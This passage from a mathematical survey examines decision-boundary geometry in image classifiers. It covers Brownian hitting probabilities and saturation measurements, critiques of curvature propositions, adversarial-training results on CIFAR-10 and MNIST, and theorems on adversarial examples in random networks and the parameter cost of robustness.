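A flat boundary is the natural baseline. In the plane, the exponent $n/(n-2)$ is undefined, so the ratio $\psi/\mu$ replaces $\tau$. This ratio is about 3.3 when a straight line cuts off a tenth of the disc's area. In high dimension, the exponent is close to 1, and a coordinate of a random point in the ball is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{t}$. A half-space at distance $d$ therefore has $\mu \approx \Phi(-d/\sqrt t)$. By the reflection principle, $\psi$ is about twice this, so $\tau$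 is about 2.

For a flat boundary much further away, $\tau$ rises steeply because the volume beyond the boundary falls faster than in the Gaussian formula. At a distance of three tenths of the ball's radius, $\tau$ exceeds 1,000 in 3072 dimensions, but $\psi$ is then below $10^{-60}$, too small for any simulation to detect.

The next table compares five error sets that each fill 1 percent of the ball, for $n = 3072$ and $t = 0.01$. The values for curved boundaries are approximate.

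| Error set | Distance from the input | $\psi$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.23 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Flat sheet, 0.01 thick | 0.16 | 10.7% | 11 |
| Ball of radius 83, bulging towards the input | 0.05 | 17% | 17 |
| Everything outside a sphere of radius 83, with the input just inside | 0.42 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| Everything outside a sphere centred on the input | 5.54 | 51% | 51 |

The sheet has a high $\tau$ because most paths that hit it end outside it. Only 1 percent of noisy copies land inside the sheet, but more than ten times as many paths touch it. Making the sheet thinner reduces $\mu$ without changing $\psi$, so $\tau$ can grow without limit.

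The two boundaries of radius 83 are barely curved, since their radius is 15 times that of the ball $B(x,r)$. Georgiev and colleagues started from this curvature in an example where they bent a flat boundary one way and then the other. Throughout, the median distance from noisy copies to the boundary stayed above 96 percent of the isoperimetric maximum, while $\tau$ changed greatly.

The reason is the particle's sideways movement. By time $s$ it has moved about $\sqrt{ns}$ parallel to the boundary, and over that distance a boundary of radius $R$ curves by about $ns/2R$, which reaches 0.18 at the end of the path. A typical noisy copy therefore lies about 0.23 from all three boundaries. The path starts 0.05 from the boundary that bulges towards the input, 0.23 from the flat one and 0.42 from the one that curves around the input. When the boundary bulges towards the input, many paths hit it early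 and then drift away. When it curves around the input, paths tend to reach it only near the end, so most of those that hit it also end beyond it, and $\tau$ falls towards 1.

Measurements from noisy copies don't show this difference, but $\tau$ and the distance from the clean input to the boundary both do. That distance differs by a factor of about nine between the two curved boundaries.

The last row depends heavily on how we measure volume. In 3072 dimensions, the outer 1 percent of a ball's volume is a layer less than 0.00002 thick, and about half of all paths reach it. If $\mu$ is instead the share of noisy copies that are errors, we get the earlier enclosing sphere of radius 5.71, $\psi$ is about 1.07 percent, and $\tau$ drops from 51 to about 1.1. For flat or slightly curved boundaries, the two measures give nearly the same result.

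### Needles

Georgiev and colleagues gave the needle as the extreme case of high $\tau$. If a cylinder of fixed length and radius $\rho$ enters the ball, its volume is proportional to $\rho^{n-1}$ and, in more than three dimensions, its capacity is proportional to $\rho^{n-3}$. Combining these with a lower bound on $\psi$, they found that $\tau$ tends to infinity as the needle gets thinner, growing at least like $\rho^{-2/(n-2)}$.

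In four dimensions, halving the needle's radius doubles this lower bound on $\tau$. In 3072 dimensions, the exponent is $-0.00065$, so doubling the bound requires a needle about $10^{462}$ times thinner. A needle that is long in one direction and thin in all the others is therefore a poor explanation for a high $\tau$ measured on images.

Sets that are thin in only one or two directions are better candidates. The sheet is thin in one direction, and a 3070-dimensional flat subspace thickened to a radius $\rho$ is thin in two. Only the particle's motion in those two directions affects whether it hits the thickened subspace, so the hitting probability is the same as for a particle in the plane and a disc of radius $\rho$. Grigor'yan and Saloff-Coste's estimates imply that this probability falls only like $1/\log(1/\rho)$ for a fixed starting point and time. The volume falls like $\rho^2$, so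 halving the radius nearly quadruples $\tau$ once $\rho$ is small.

### What a hitting probability implies about distance

A large $\psi$ can prove that the boundary is close, if we know something about its shape. Take the plane that touches the error set at the point nearest to the input, and suppose that all errors lie behind it. A particle has to cross this plane before it can hit an error, so $\psi$ is at most $2\Phi(-d/\sqrt t)$, and therefore

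$$d \;\leq\; -\sqrt{t}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\psi}{2}\right).$$

For $\psi = 2\%$ and $t = 0.01$, the limit is 0.23. This follows from the paper's formula for flat boundaries and the tangent-plane condition it uses for its curvature results.

The sheet and the bulging boundary show what following the Brownian path adds to testing noisy copies. Both have a 1 percent error rate under noise, the same as the half-space, so the half-space formula puts both boundaries at a distance of 0.23. The hitting probabilities give a distance of 0.16 for the sheet, which is exact, and at most 0.14 for the bulging boundary, whose true distance is 0.05.

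The boundary that curves around the input doesn't satisfy the condition. Its hitting probability of 1.4 percent would limit its distance from the input to 0.25, but the actual distance is 0.42. If we know nothing about the boundary's shape, the worst case is again a sphere centred on the input. For $\psi = 2\%$ we can then conclude only that some error lies within about 5.7 of the input, which is close to the typical length of the noise.

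A small $\psi$ does not prove that the boundary is far away, and neither does a low error rate under noise. Suppose the errors form a ball of radius 0.1 whose edge is 0.001 from the input. In 3072 dimensions, the probability that a Brownian particle starting at the input ever hits the ball is $(0.1/0.101)^{3070}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-14}$. Almost every direction leads away from the ball, and the particle is soon so far away that it rarely returns. Georgiev and colleagues give another example, a dense collection of thin needles, where the average distance to the boundary and the chance of a hit are both very small.

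The same limitation appears in the geometry problem from which the method came. Georgiev and Mukherjee (2016), in *Nodal Geometry, Heat Diffusion and Brownian Motion*, studied the regions into which a vibrating surface divides, separated by lines that stay still. Let $\lambda$ be the eigenvalue of the vibration, which grows with its frequency. They started a particle at the point $x_0$ where a region vibrates most strongly. If $p$ is the probability that it leaves the region by time $t$, the vibration pattern $\varphi$ satisfies

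$$e^{-\lambda t}\varphi(x_0) \leq (1-p)\,\varphi(x_0),$$

because the left-hand side is the average of $\varphi$ over the particle's final positions, counting only the paths that stay inside. So $p$ is at most $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is small for short times. By the capacity argument, everything outside the region can fill only a small share of a suitable ball around $x_0$. Georgiev and Mukherjee only sketched some steps of the proof, but *The inner radius of nodal domains in high dimensions* (2023) proves the result again with estimates for the heat equation.

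They noted that their argument cannot exclude sharp spikes that reach into the ball, because a spike of tiny capacity hardly changes the escape probability. *Some applications of heat flow to Laplace eigenfunctions* (2021) argues that such spikes cannot exist in the plane, because the distance to a curve alone sets a minimum probability of hitting it. Two-dimensional pictures of decision boundaries are therefore misleading about such spikes.

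A limit on curvature would make a small $\psi$ informative in high dimension. If the error set contains a ball of radius $q$ that touches the boundary at its nearest point, a particle with unlimited time hits the ball with probability at least $(q/(q+d))^{n-2}$, or roughly $e^{-nd/q}$. For $q = 83$ and $d = 0.05$, the bound is about 16 percent. But $q$ must be comparable to $nd$ to guarantee a reasonable chance of a hit, so the boundary must be very nearly flat.

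### Does a high saturation mean a curved boundary?

Georgiev and colleagues stated informally that, for a fixed distance to the boundary, a larger $\tau$ implies more curvature. They support this in an appendix with three propositions that all assume the errors lie behind the tangent plane at the nearest point.

The first proposition is that, at a given distance, only a flat boundary can have the lowest possible $\tau$. The proof cuts a small piece from a curved part of the error set and reattaches it further from the input. The volume stays the same, and the proof concludes that $\psi$ falls because

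$$\int_0^T\!\!\int_E p(t,x,y)\,dy\,dt$$

falls. But this integral is the average time that the particle spends in $E$, not the probability that it gets there. The two behave differently even for a flat sheet. Doubling the thickness of the sheet in the table nearly doubles the time that particles spend in it, without changing the probability of a hit. In Grigor'yan and Saloff-Coste's formulas for hitting probability, the integral runs over the equilibrium measure on the surface instead of the volume.

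A counterexample shows that the proposition itself is false. The boundary of radius 83 that curves around the input has $\tau = 1.4$, and all its errors inside the ball $B(x,r)$ lie behind a plane about 0.23 from the input. We can add an extremely thin thread of errors that runs from this boundary straight towards the input and stops 0.20 away. The tip of the thread is then the nearest error, and every error in the ball lies behind the tangent plane at the tip, as the proposition requires. The thread adds almost nothing to $\psi$ or $\mu$, so $\tau$ stays at 1.4, whereas a flat boundary at distance 0.20 has a $\tau$ of 2.

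The second proposition gives a lower bound on the maximum curvature $\kappa_{\max}$, provided it is already above some constant:

$$\kappa_{\max} \;\geq\; \frac{\tau^{1/n}}{r}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt t}\right)^{-1/(n-2)}.$$

The proof compares the volume of $E$ with that of a ball of radius $1/\kappa_{\max}$ inside it. In high dimension, the roots in the bound make it nearly independent of $\tau$. For $n = 3072$ and $d = 2.33\sqrt t$, raising $\tau$ from 2 to 1,000 raises the lower bound from $1.002/r$ to $1.004/r$. Both values barely improve on $1/r$, the minimum curvature of any ball that fits inside $B(x,r)$.

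The third proposition concerns curvature averaged over the boundary, and its central idea is sound. If all errors lie behind the tangent plane, $\psi$ is at most $2\Phi(-d/\sqrt t)$, so in high dimension $\mu$ is at most about $2\Phi(-d/\sqrt t)/\tau$. The whole region behind the plane fills about $\Phi(-d/\sqrt t)$ of the ball, so with $\tau = 20$ the errors fill at most about a tenth of that region. If the boundary is a single surface above the plane and all points beyond it are errors, it has to bend away from the plane to leave the rest of the region free of errors.

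This conclusion does not apply to the flat sheet, because its boundary is two parallel planes. Neither plane bends, but $\tau$ is 11. The sheet does count as highly curved under the touching-ball definition that Georgiev and colleagues take from Fawzi and his co-authors. A ball inside a sheet 0.01 thick has a radius of at most 0.005, so the sheet's curvature is 1/0.005 = 200. A high $\tau$ can therefore mean that the error region is thin, even if its boundary is flat.

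## What did Brownian measurements find in trained networks?

Georgiev and colleagues first measured $\tau$ in networks with two-dimensional inputs, whose decision boundaries they could draw. The data were 1,250 points near a circle, in two classes that alternated along it. Around each point they chose a disc in which errors filled a tenth of the area, so a straight boundary would have a $\tau$ of about 3.3. In a five-layer network with 20 units per layer, $\tau$ clustered around 3 and 4.3. The lower values came from points in long, thin regions with nearly straight edges, and the higher ones from points in small pockets. In a network with 100 units per layer, most points lay in small pockets and had values near 4.3.

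Nobody can draw the whole boundary of an image classifier, so there we can only ask which model shapes would give the measured $\tau$.

### Networks and training methods

For CIFAR-10, Georgiev and colleagues used Wide-ResNet-28-10 (a large convolutional network) and three smaller ResNets with 32, 44 and 56 layers. For MNIST, they used LeNet-5 (a small early convolutional network) and a plain six-layer convolutional network.

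They trained each network in three ways: normally, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.4, and adversarially with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. Because FGSM training does not always protect against stronger attacks, they also trained two of the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). They trained one LeNet-5 on "Brownian" examples, which are the points where random paths from the training images first hit the decision boundary. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

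| Network | Ordinary | Noise | FGSM | PGD | Brownian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.64% | 86.07% | 87.10% | 85.05% | – |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 91.81% | 84.36% | 86.13% | – | – |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.36% | 84.09% | 88.20% | – | – |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 92.77% | 84.09% | 87.53% | – | – |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 99.00% | 99.02% | 98.99% | 98.55% | 97.17% |
| CNN, MNIST | 98.99% | 98.93% | 98.65% | – | – |

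For each of 1,000 test images, they chose the radius $r$ of a ball around the image so that errors filled 1 percent of the ball, as estimated from 10,000 random points. They simulated 10,000 Brownian paths from the image, each with 400 steps and a running time of $t = r^2/n$, and counted the paths that hit an error. To measure isoperimetric saturation (the median distance from noisy copies to an error, divided by the largest value the Gaussian inequality allows), they ran 400 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies. A flat boundary would have an isoperimetric saturation of 1 and a $\tau$ of about 2.0 on both datasets.

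### What changed with training

In the Wide-ResNet and LeNet-5, both kinds of defence increased the radius at which errors fill 1 percent of the ball, and noise training increased it most. Defences also raised isoperimetric saturation towards 1, consistent with the results of Ford and colleagues.

$\tau$ did not follow this pattern. FGSM and PGD training had little effect on it, while noise training consistently lowered it. The values did not settle around 2.0 under any of the training methods and, according to the appendix, mostly stayed well below it. Georgiev and colleagues published these results as box plots without a table of medians, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

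Some networks did not follow the main pattern. In the three smaller ResNets, adversarial training also lowered $\tau$, so the ordinarily trained versions had values closest to that of a flat boundary. Isoperimetric saturation in these ResNets rose with defence training but varied more between images than in the Wide-ResNet. In the CNN, isoperimetric saturation was high but did not clearly rise with defence training.

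The Brownian-trained LeNet-5 had much higher values of $\tau$ than the other versions, with about the same isoperimetric saturation. Trained networks, like constructed examples, can therefore differ greatly in one measure and very little in the other. The Brownian-trained network was also the least accurate of the LeNet-5 versions under every attack and corruption in the comparison.

The box plots leave out extreme values. The value of $\tau$ exceeded 10 for up to 1.3 percent of images with ordinary training, 2.1 percent with adversarial training and 2.6 percent with noise training. Georgiev and colleagues suggested that a defence imposes extra geometric conditions on the boundary, and that these sometimes conflict and produce spiky regions.

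### How accurate are the measurements?

The paper gives no error bars for $\tau$, but we can calculate the likely errors from the settings.

A simulated path is a series of jumps, and it can cross the boundary and return between two checks. For a flat boundary, checking only after each jump has nearly the same effect as moving the boundary away by 0.58 times the typical jump in the perpendicular direction, a standard correction for random walks. With 400 steps, that jump is $\sqrt t/20$. A boundary at $2.33\sqrt t$ then behaves like one at $2.36\sqrt t$, and $\tau$ falls from 2.0 to about 1.85. (Another passage in the appendix mentions about 10,000 steps, which would give 1.97.)

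Counting samples gives each image's $\tau$ a random error of roughly 12 percent, which combines the errors of two estimates. About 185 of the 10,000 paths would hit a flat boundary, with a standard deviation of 14, or 7 percent. The estimate of the error volume is based on about 100 of 10,000 points, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. If every boundary were flat, half of the measured $\tau$ values would lie between about 1.7 and 2.0, and 95 percent between 1.4 and 2.3.

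A counting error that changes $\mu$ from 1.0 to 1.1 percent changes isoperimetric saturation by only about 2 percent, because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ hardly changes. The isoperimetric values are therefore less scattered than the values of $\tau$ partly because the same errors affect them less.

The random errors nearly cancel over 1,000 images, leaving an uncertainty of about half a percent in the median, so the drop in $\tau$ after noise training is unlikely to come from counting error. It could still depend on the particular training run, since Georgiev and colleagues report no repeated runs with different starting weights.

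The gap below the flat value is partly an artefact of missed crossings, so it should be measured from 1.85 instead of 2.0. To match the CIFAR-10 results for defended networks, Georgiev and colleagues proposed a nearly flat boundary that curves around the image with a radius of about $12.3r$. Its true $\tau$ is about 1.4. If typical measured values were also about 1.4, missed crossings would explain about a quarter of the gap below 2.0 and the rest would be real. A boundary with a radius of about $19r$ would then fit better.

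The values above 10 are also real, since they require about 1,000 hits where a flat boundary would give 185. But there is only weak evidence that their frequency differs between training methods. The percentages correspond to at most 13, 21 and 26 images out of 1,000, each with a standard error of about 4 or 5 images. The excess for adversarial training could be chance, and the excess for noise training is about twice its standard error.

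### Do the results show fine-scale irregularities?

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that defences flatten the boundary overall but leave "wiggles and pockets" on a finer scale. Two of them went further in an article for the Lamarr Institute, writing that robust networks also have locally sharp and jagged boundaries, and that their robustness seems to come from properties other than flatness.

Their bent-boundary model supports only the weaker conclusion that high isoperimetric saturation does not prove that a boundary is flat. The model surface is smooth and has no wiggles or pockets.

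Pockets close to an image don't fit the measurements either, because they raise $\tau$, as in the two-dimensional networks, and most values for images were below the value for a flat boundary. Having several wrong labels nearby also doesn't explain the low values. If each label has its own flat boundary and the error regions hardly overlap, the hitting probabilities and the volumes both add across labels, so $\tau$ stays near 2. A low value suggests that the boundary curves gently around the image, though it could also have small wiggles.

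At the same 1 percent error volume, a flat boundary is $2.3\sqrt t$ from the clean image, while one that curves around the image is $4.6\sqrt t$ away if its radius is $12.3r$ and $3.8\sqrt t$ away if its radius is $19r$. A $\tau$ below 2 would therefore mean that the nearest error is further from the clean image than the half-space formula predicts. Ford and colleagues saw such a deviation in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

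The images with $\tau$ above 10 are better candidates for pockets or thin error regions, but a gently curved boundary could also produce such values. By the same calculation, a boundary that bulges towards the image with a radius of $17r$ has a $\tau$ of 10, although it is less curved than the surface Georgiev and colleagues proposed for typical images. The path count alone can't distinguish a gentle bulge from a thin sheet. The simulation also tends to miss very thin sheets, since a path can jump over them.

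Georgiev and colleagues also inferred that defences do little to protect a network against random Brownian attacks, but this is true only if the attacker's paths get longer as the radius grows. If a defence doubles the radius and the boundary is flat, a path of the original duration hits an error about three times in a million, compared with once in 50 before the defence.

### Other evidence on the shape of robust boundaries

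No other group appears to have measured $\tau$ or repeated these experiments, but several have used other methods to study how adversarial training changes the boundary.

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) further trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples. In random two-dimensional slices, the decision boundaries became flatter and moved away from the images. The curvature of the loss, measured at 100 test images by comparing the loss gradient at nearby points, also dropped sharply on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

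To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained new networks with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial examples. Under PGD attacks of up to $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 0 to 36.3 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for adversarial training. Flatness seems to produce much of the robustness, contrary to the Lamarr Institute article. These measurements don't rule out finer irregularities, because they chose a step size to exclude very local variation.

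Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, calculated the curvature of the boundary itself. They examined ten nearby boundary points for each of 50 CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-50 with smooth activation functions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, but at every point it still curved towards the image in some directions and away in others. In ordinary networks, the boundary tended to curve slightly away from the image when averaged over directions, so that it curved around the image. A Brownian path moves in all directions, so $\tau$ depends on this average and would be below 2 for such a boundary.

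Their results can be compatible with adversarial training leaving $\tau$ unchanged, because $\tau$ depends on the boundary's curvature multiplied by $r$. If training doubles the distance to the boundary and halves the curvature, the new boundary is a magnified copy of the old one. It has the same $\tau$ but is flatter at any fixed distance.

For each image, Paiton and colleagues also searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. They took this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come from isolated errors or sharp protrusions of the boundary.

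A boundary can face a different direction without changing its curvature. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) measured how far an image must move to change its label when only its coarse patterns or only its fine detail may change. An ordinary ImageNet network was much easier to fool with coarse patterns. Adversarial training increased the distance most for fine detail, where the distance was already far larger than the perturbations used in training. $\tau$ doesn't reflect this change, because a flat boundary has the same $\tau$ whichever way it faces.

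Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, concluded that robust networks have more complex boundaries, which sounds closer to the "wiggles and pockets" reading. They used "complexity" to mean the number of flat pieces a boundary needs. For each training image, they found the closest weighted average of neighbouring images from another class. If a classifier must give that average the original image's label, a single flat piece no longer separates the image from those neighbours.

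On CIFAR-10, the closest such average was 0.58 from its image, while the closest two images of different classes were 2.75 apart. Kienitz and colleagues tested networks on 132 averages that lay unusually close to their images. In one pair of networks, the ordinary network kept the original label for 62 percent of these averages and the robust network for 79 percent. In another pair, the figures were 52 and 93 percent. Most of these averages are blurred pictures without a recognisable object, so their correct label is unclear. In any case, a boundary can have more pieces overall and still be flatter near each image.

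Theory also gives a reason to expect smoother boundaries from adversarial training. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts a proof that, as the permitted perturbation shrinks to zero, adversarial training selects a classifier whose boundary has the smallest perimeter among those with the lowest possible error rate. Needless wiggles would add to the perimeter. However, the proof concerns ideal solutions of the training problem, and a network trained on a finite dataset with large perturbations may differ.

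In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measured the size of the boundary's surface, which is closer to what $\tau$ was meant to capture. They estimated it from the share of random points that lie within a small distance of the boundary. They varied dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate on new images, but the relationship was less stable in fully connected networks. They didn't compare ordinary with adversarial training, so their results don't settle whether defences leave pockets behind.

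### A bound on errors on new data

Georgiev and colleagues also used hitting probabilities to bound how many errors a network makes on new data. Their method replaces the trained network $f$ with a simpler network $g$ that behaves almost identically, because a simpler network has less capacity to memorise its training data. They call $g$ an $\eta$-compression of $f$ if their hitting probabilities differ by less than $\eta$ for every training input, label and running time.

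Suppose that $g$ has $q$ parameters, each with $v$ possible values, and that there are $m$ training examples. Let $\bar\psi_f(t)$ be the average hitting probability of $f$ over those examples. With probability at least $1 - v^{-q}$, the error rate of $g$ on new data is at most

$$\bar\psi_f(t) + \eta + \sqrt{\frac{q \ln v}{m}}.$$

The proof first bounds the error rate of $g$ by its average hitting probability on new data, since a path starting at a misclassified input has already hit the error set. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how much this average hitting probability can exceed the average over the training examples. The square-root term is large enough for this limit to hold for all $v^q$ possible versions of $g$ at once. Replacing $g$'s hitting probabilities with those of $f$ adds at most $\eta$.

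The square-root term is large unless $g$ has very few parameters. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 16 possible values per parameter, the term is 0.74 for 10,000 parameters and 0.24 for 1,000.

A hitting probability can only grow with time, so the bound is lowest as $t$ approaches zero, where $\bar\psi_f(t)$ becomes the ordinary training error of $f$. A low hitting probability at longer times can therefore help only indirectly, by making it easier to find a small $g$ with nearly the same hitting probabilities. Georgiev and colleagues showed how to construct such a $g$ for fully connected networks whose decision boundaries, seen from each layer, are flat or have limited curvature. The construction keeps a random selection of each layer's weights, favouring large ones, and rescales them. For a fixed accuracy, the number of weights it keeps grows logarithmically with the layer's size.

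The guarantee applies to $g$, not to $f$. Other researchers have transferred similar guarantees from a compressed network to the original, but Georgiev and colleagues chose not to do this and treated the result for $g$ as a reasonable indication of how $f$ would perform. They didn't calculate the bound for any of their trained networks. Their conference slides link low emitted heat to better generalization and robustness, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

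## What do isoperimetric arguments prove about neural networks in particular?

The bounds for arbitrary classifiers don't depend on a network's architecture, weights or training. Theorems about networks themselves mainly cover two special cases: networks whose weights are still random, and networks that fit noisy training labels.

### Networks with random weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The simplest random network is a linear classifier that labels an input by the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where the $n$ weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/n$. For an input of length $\sqrt n$, the output is a standard normal variable and the weight vector has length close to 1, so the distance to the boundary is about $|f(x)|$, with a median of 0.67. In the 3072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, this median is 1.2 percent of the input's length. For inputs of any length, the distance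 is of order $|x|/\sqrt n$.

Deeper random networks follow the same rule. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) covers fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is narrower than the one before. It proves that an input $x$ usually has an input with the opposite label within about $|x|/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and that following the gradient in small steps finds one. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that one gradient step of this length is enough for two layers. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to more layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural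 Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the condition on width.

These networks are easy to fool because they are almost linear over short distances. Suppose the output at $x$ has absolute value at most $a$, the gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$. Following the gradient for that distance changes the output by at least $\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$, which is enough to change its sign. For random weights and an input of length $\sqrt n$, $a$ and $C$ do not depend on $n$, so the step is short compared with the input.

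### Rotating the input instead of redrawing the network

None of these results covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, gives a short proof that these networks have adversarial examples when their weights are random. The proof uses isoperimetry on a group of rotations.

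An input with $m$ positions and $k$ numbers, called channels, at each position has $n = km$ dimensions. The first layer multiplies the channels by a random weight matrix, so applying the same rotation $U$ to the channels at every position has the same effect as rotating the weights. Gaussian weights have the same distribution after a rotation. Testing a random network on a fixed input is therefore equivalent to fixing the network and testing it on a randomly rotated copy of the input.

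The rotations themselves satisfy an isoperimetric inequality. Measure the distance between two rotations by the square root of the summed squared differences of their matrix entries. If a set $A$ contains a share $q$ of all rotations, its $\epsilon$-expansion contains at least

$$1 - e^{-(k-2)\,\epsilon^2 q^2/8}.$$

Suppose the network gives each of its two labels to at least a fraction $q$ of the rotated inputs. Expanding both sets of rotations shows that nearly every rotated input is close to one with the other label.

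For this we need to know $q$. Daniely's first theorem assumes that $k$ is even and that all activation functions are odd, meaning $\sigma(-t) = -\sigma(t)$. Reversing the sign of every channel is then a rotation that also reverses the network's output, so each label covers half of the rotated inputs. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, either $f(x) = 0$ or a differently labelled input lies within

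$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{k-2}}\,\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}.$$

Here $\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the spectral norm of the input written as a $k \times m$ matrix. It lies between $|x|/\sqrt{\min(k,m)}$ and $|x|$. Only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as they are independent of the first.

For a probability of 95 percent, $\tau$ is about 10.9. A fully connected first layer treats a CIFAR-10 image as one position with 3072 channels, so by the theorem the distance to a differently labelled input is at most 20 percent of the image's Euclidean norm. The rotated inputs fill an entire sphere in this case, so Lévy's inequality can be applied directly. It gives a tighter bound of 3.5 percent, which a random linear classifier attains.

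The formula contains the number of channels per position instead of the full dimension. Colour images have three channels per pixel, too few for the theorem to apply. Even with four, it would allow distances of more than three times the input's length, but $-x$, which has the opposite label, is only twice that length away. The theorem is more informative when the first layer reads an image in separate patches. A $224 \times 224$ colour image has 196 patches of $16 \times 16$ pixels, each with 768 numbers, and the limit is between 3 and 39 percent of the image's length, depending on the spectral norm. Patches of a photograph resemble one another, which raises the spectral norm and moves the limit towards the upper end of this range.

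ReLU is not an odd function, so Daniely's second theorem uses a different argument to show that neither label is rare. It assumes a fixed depth, Gaussian weights, vectors of equal length at every position, and more channels in each layer than the logarithm of the input size. The proof takes about $\sqrt{\log k}$ randomly rotated inputs and shows that they are still well separated at the last layer. The random weights of that layer then almost always give some of them positive outputs and others negative ones. A very rare label would seldom appear in so small a sample, so each label must cover at least a share $1/\log k$ of the inputs. This raises the distance limit by a factor of order $\log k$.

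Daniely proved that these adversarial examples exist but gave no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) showed that one gradient step finds them with probability at least 95 percent, at a distance of order $|x|/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now the full input dimension. This is the best possible order, because a random linear classifier's boundary is no closer. The proof uses Fourier analysis to bound how much each convolutional layer can stretch its input, and it doesn't use isoperimetry. The theorem assumes that the depth is fixed, the activations are smooth (which excludes ReLU), and the number of channels is not too small and doesn't increase much from layer to layer.

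### From random weights to trained ones

The random-network theorems show that a decision boundary can be close to inputs without training, unusual data or mislabelled examples. But a random network has no task, so its "adversarial examples" are only changes in prediction. The proofs also stop applying once training begins, because the weights then depend on the data and their distribution is no longer the same after a rotation. Training from random weights can also produce a classifier with no errors, as it did for the quadratic network that separated two concentric spheres.

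Training can also leave part of the random initialization in place. Gradient descent changes the weight vectors of a fully connected first layer only by adding multiples of training inputs. If all training inputs lie in a subspace, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to it keep their random starting values, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. The network can then remain sensitive to changes that never occur in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that trained networks of this kind have adversarial examples.

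The guarantee for random networks does not account for how close trained networks' decision boundaries are to their inputs. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, Lévy's inequality implies that at least a quarter of random fully connected networks with odd activations have a decision boundary within 0.57 percent of the input's length. In the generator experiments of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, trained CIFAR-10 networks had a boundary within 0.02 to 0.20 percent for a quarter of the images. The comparison is rough because the trained networks had ten labels instead of two.

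### Parameters and smoothness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked how many parameters a neural network needs to fit data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the largest change in the output $f$ per unit of distance between inputs.

Their data are $N$ independent examples $(x_i, y_i)$, with inputs in $n$ dimensions and labels between $-1$ and 1. The labels are noisy: even someone who knew the true relationship exactly would have a mean squared error of $\sigma^2 > 0$. The inputs, scaled to a typical length of about 1, satisfy isoperimetry in the following form. For every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

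$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \geq t\big) \leq 2e^{-nt^2/(2cL^2)},$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not grow with $n$. If we take $f$ to be the distance to a set, which has $L = 1$, this implies that most inputs are at nearly the same distance from the set. Gaussian inputs with variance $1/n$ per coordinate satisfy the condition, and so do uniform inputs on a sphere.

Finally, the network has $p$ parameters of moderate size, and small changes to them change its output only slightly. Then, with high probability, every such network whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ has

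$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nn}{p}},$$

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting $N$ labels takes about $N$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $Nn$.

The idea of the proof is clearest when the labels are coin flips, $+1$ or $-1$, and $f$ fits all of them exactly. Fix one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data, and suppose its mean is at most zero. To output 1, it has to be at least 1 above its mean, which happens with probability at most $2e^{-n/(2cL^2)}$. About half of the labels are $+1$, so the probability that $f$ fits all of them is roughly $e^{-Nn/(4cL^2)}$. (If the mean is positive, the same argument works for the label $-1$.) With $M$ functions to choose from, the probability that any of them fits is at most

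$$M\,e^{-Nn/(4cL^2)}.$$

This is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $Nn/(4c\ln M)$. A network with $p$ parameters has infinitely many settings, but each is close enough to some point on a fine grid, and $\ln M$ for the grid is about $p$ times a logarithm.

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $Nn$ is about 154 million. The table omits constants and logarithms. Its last column gives the certified radius $1/L$ for an input with score 1.

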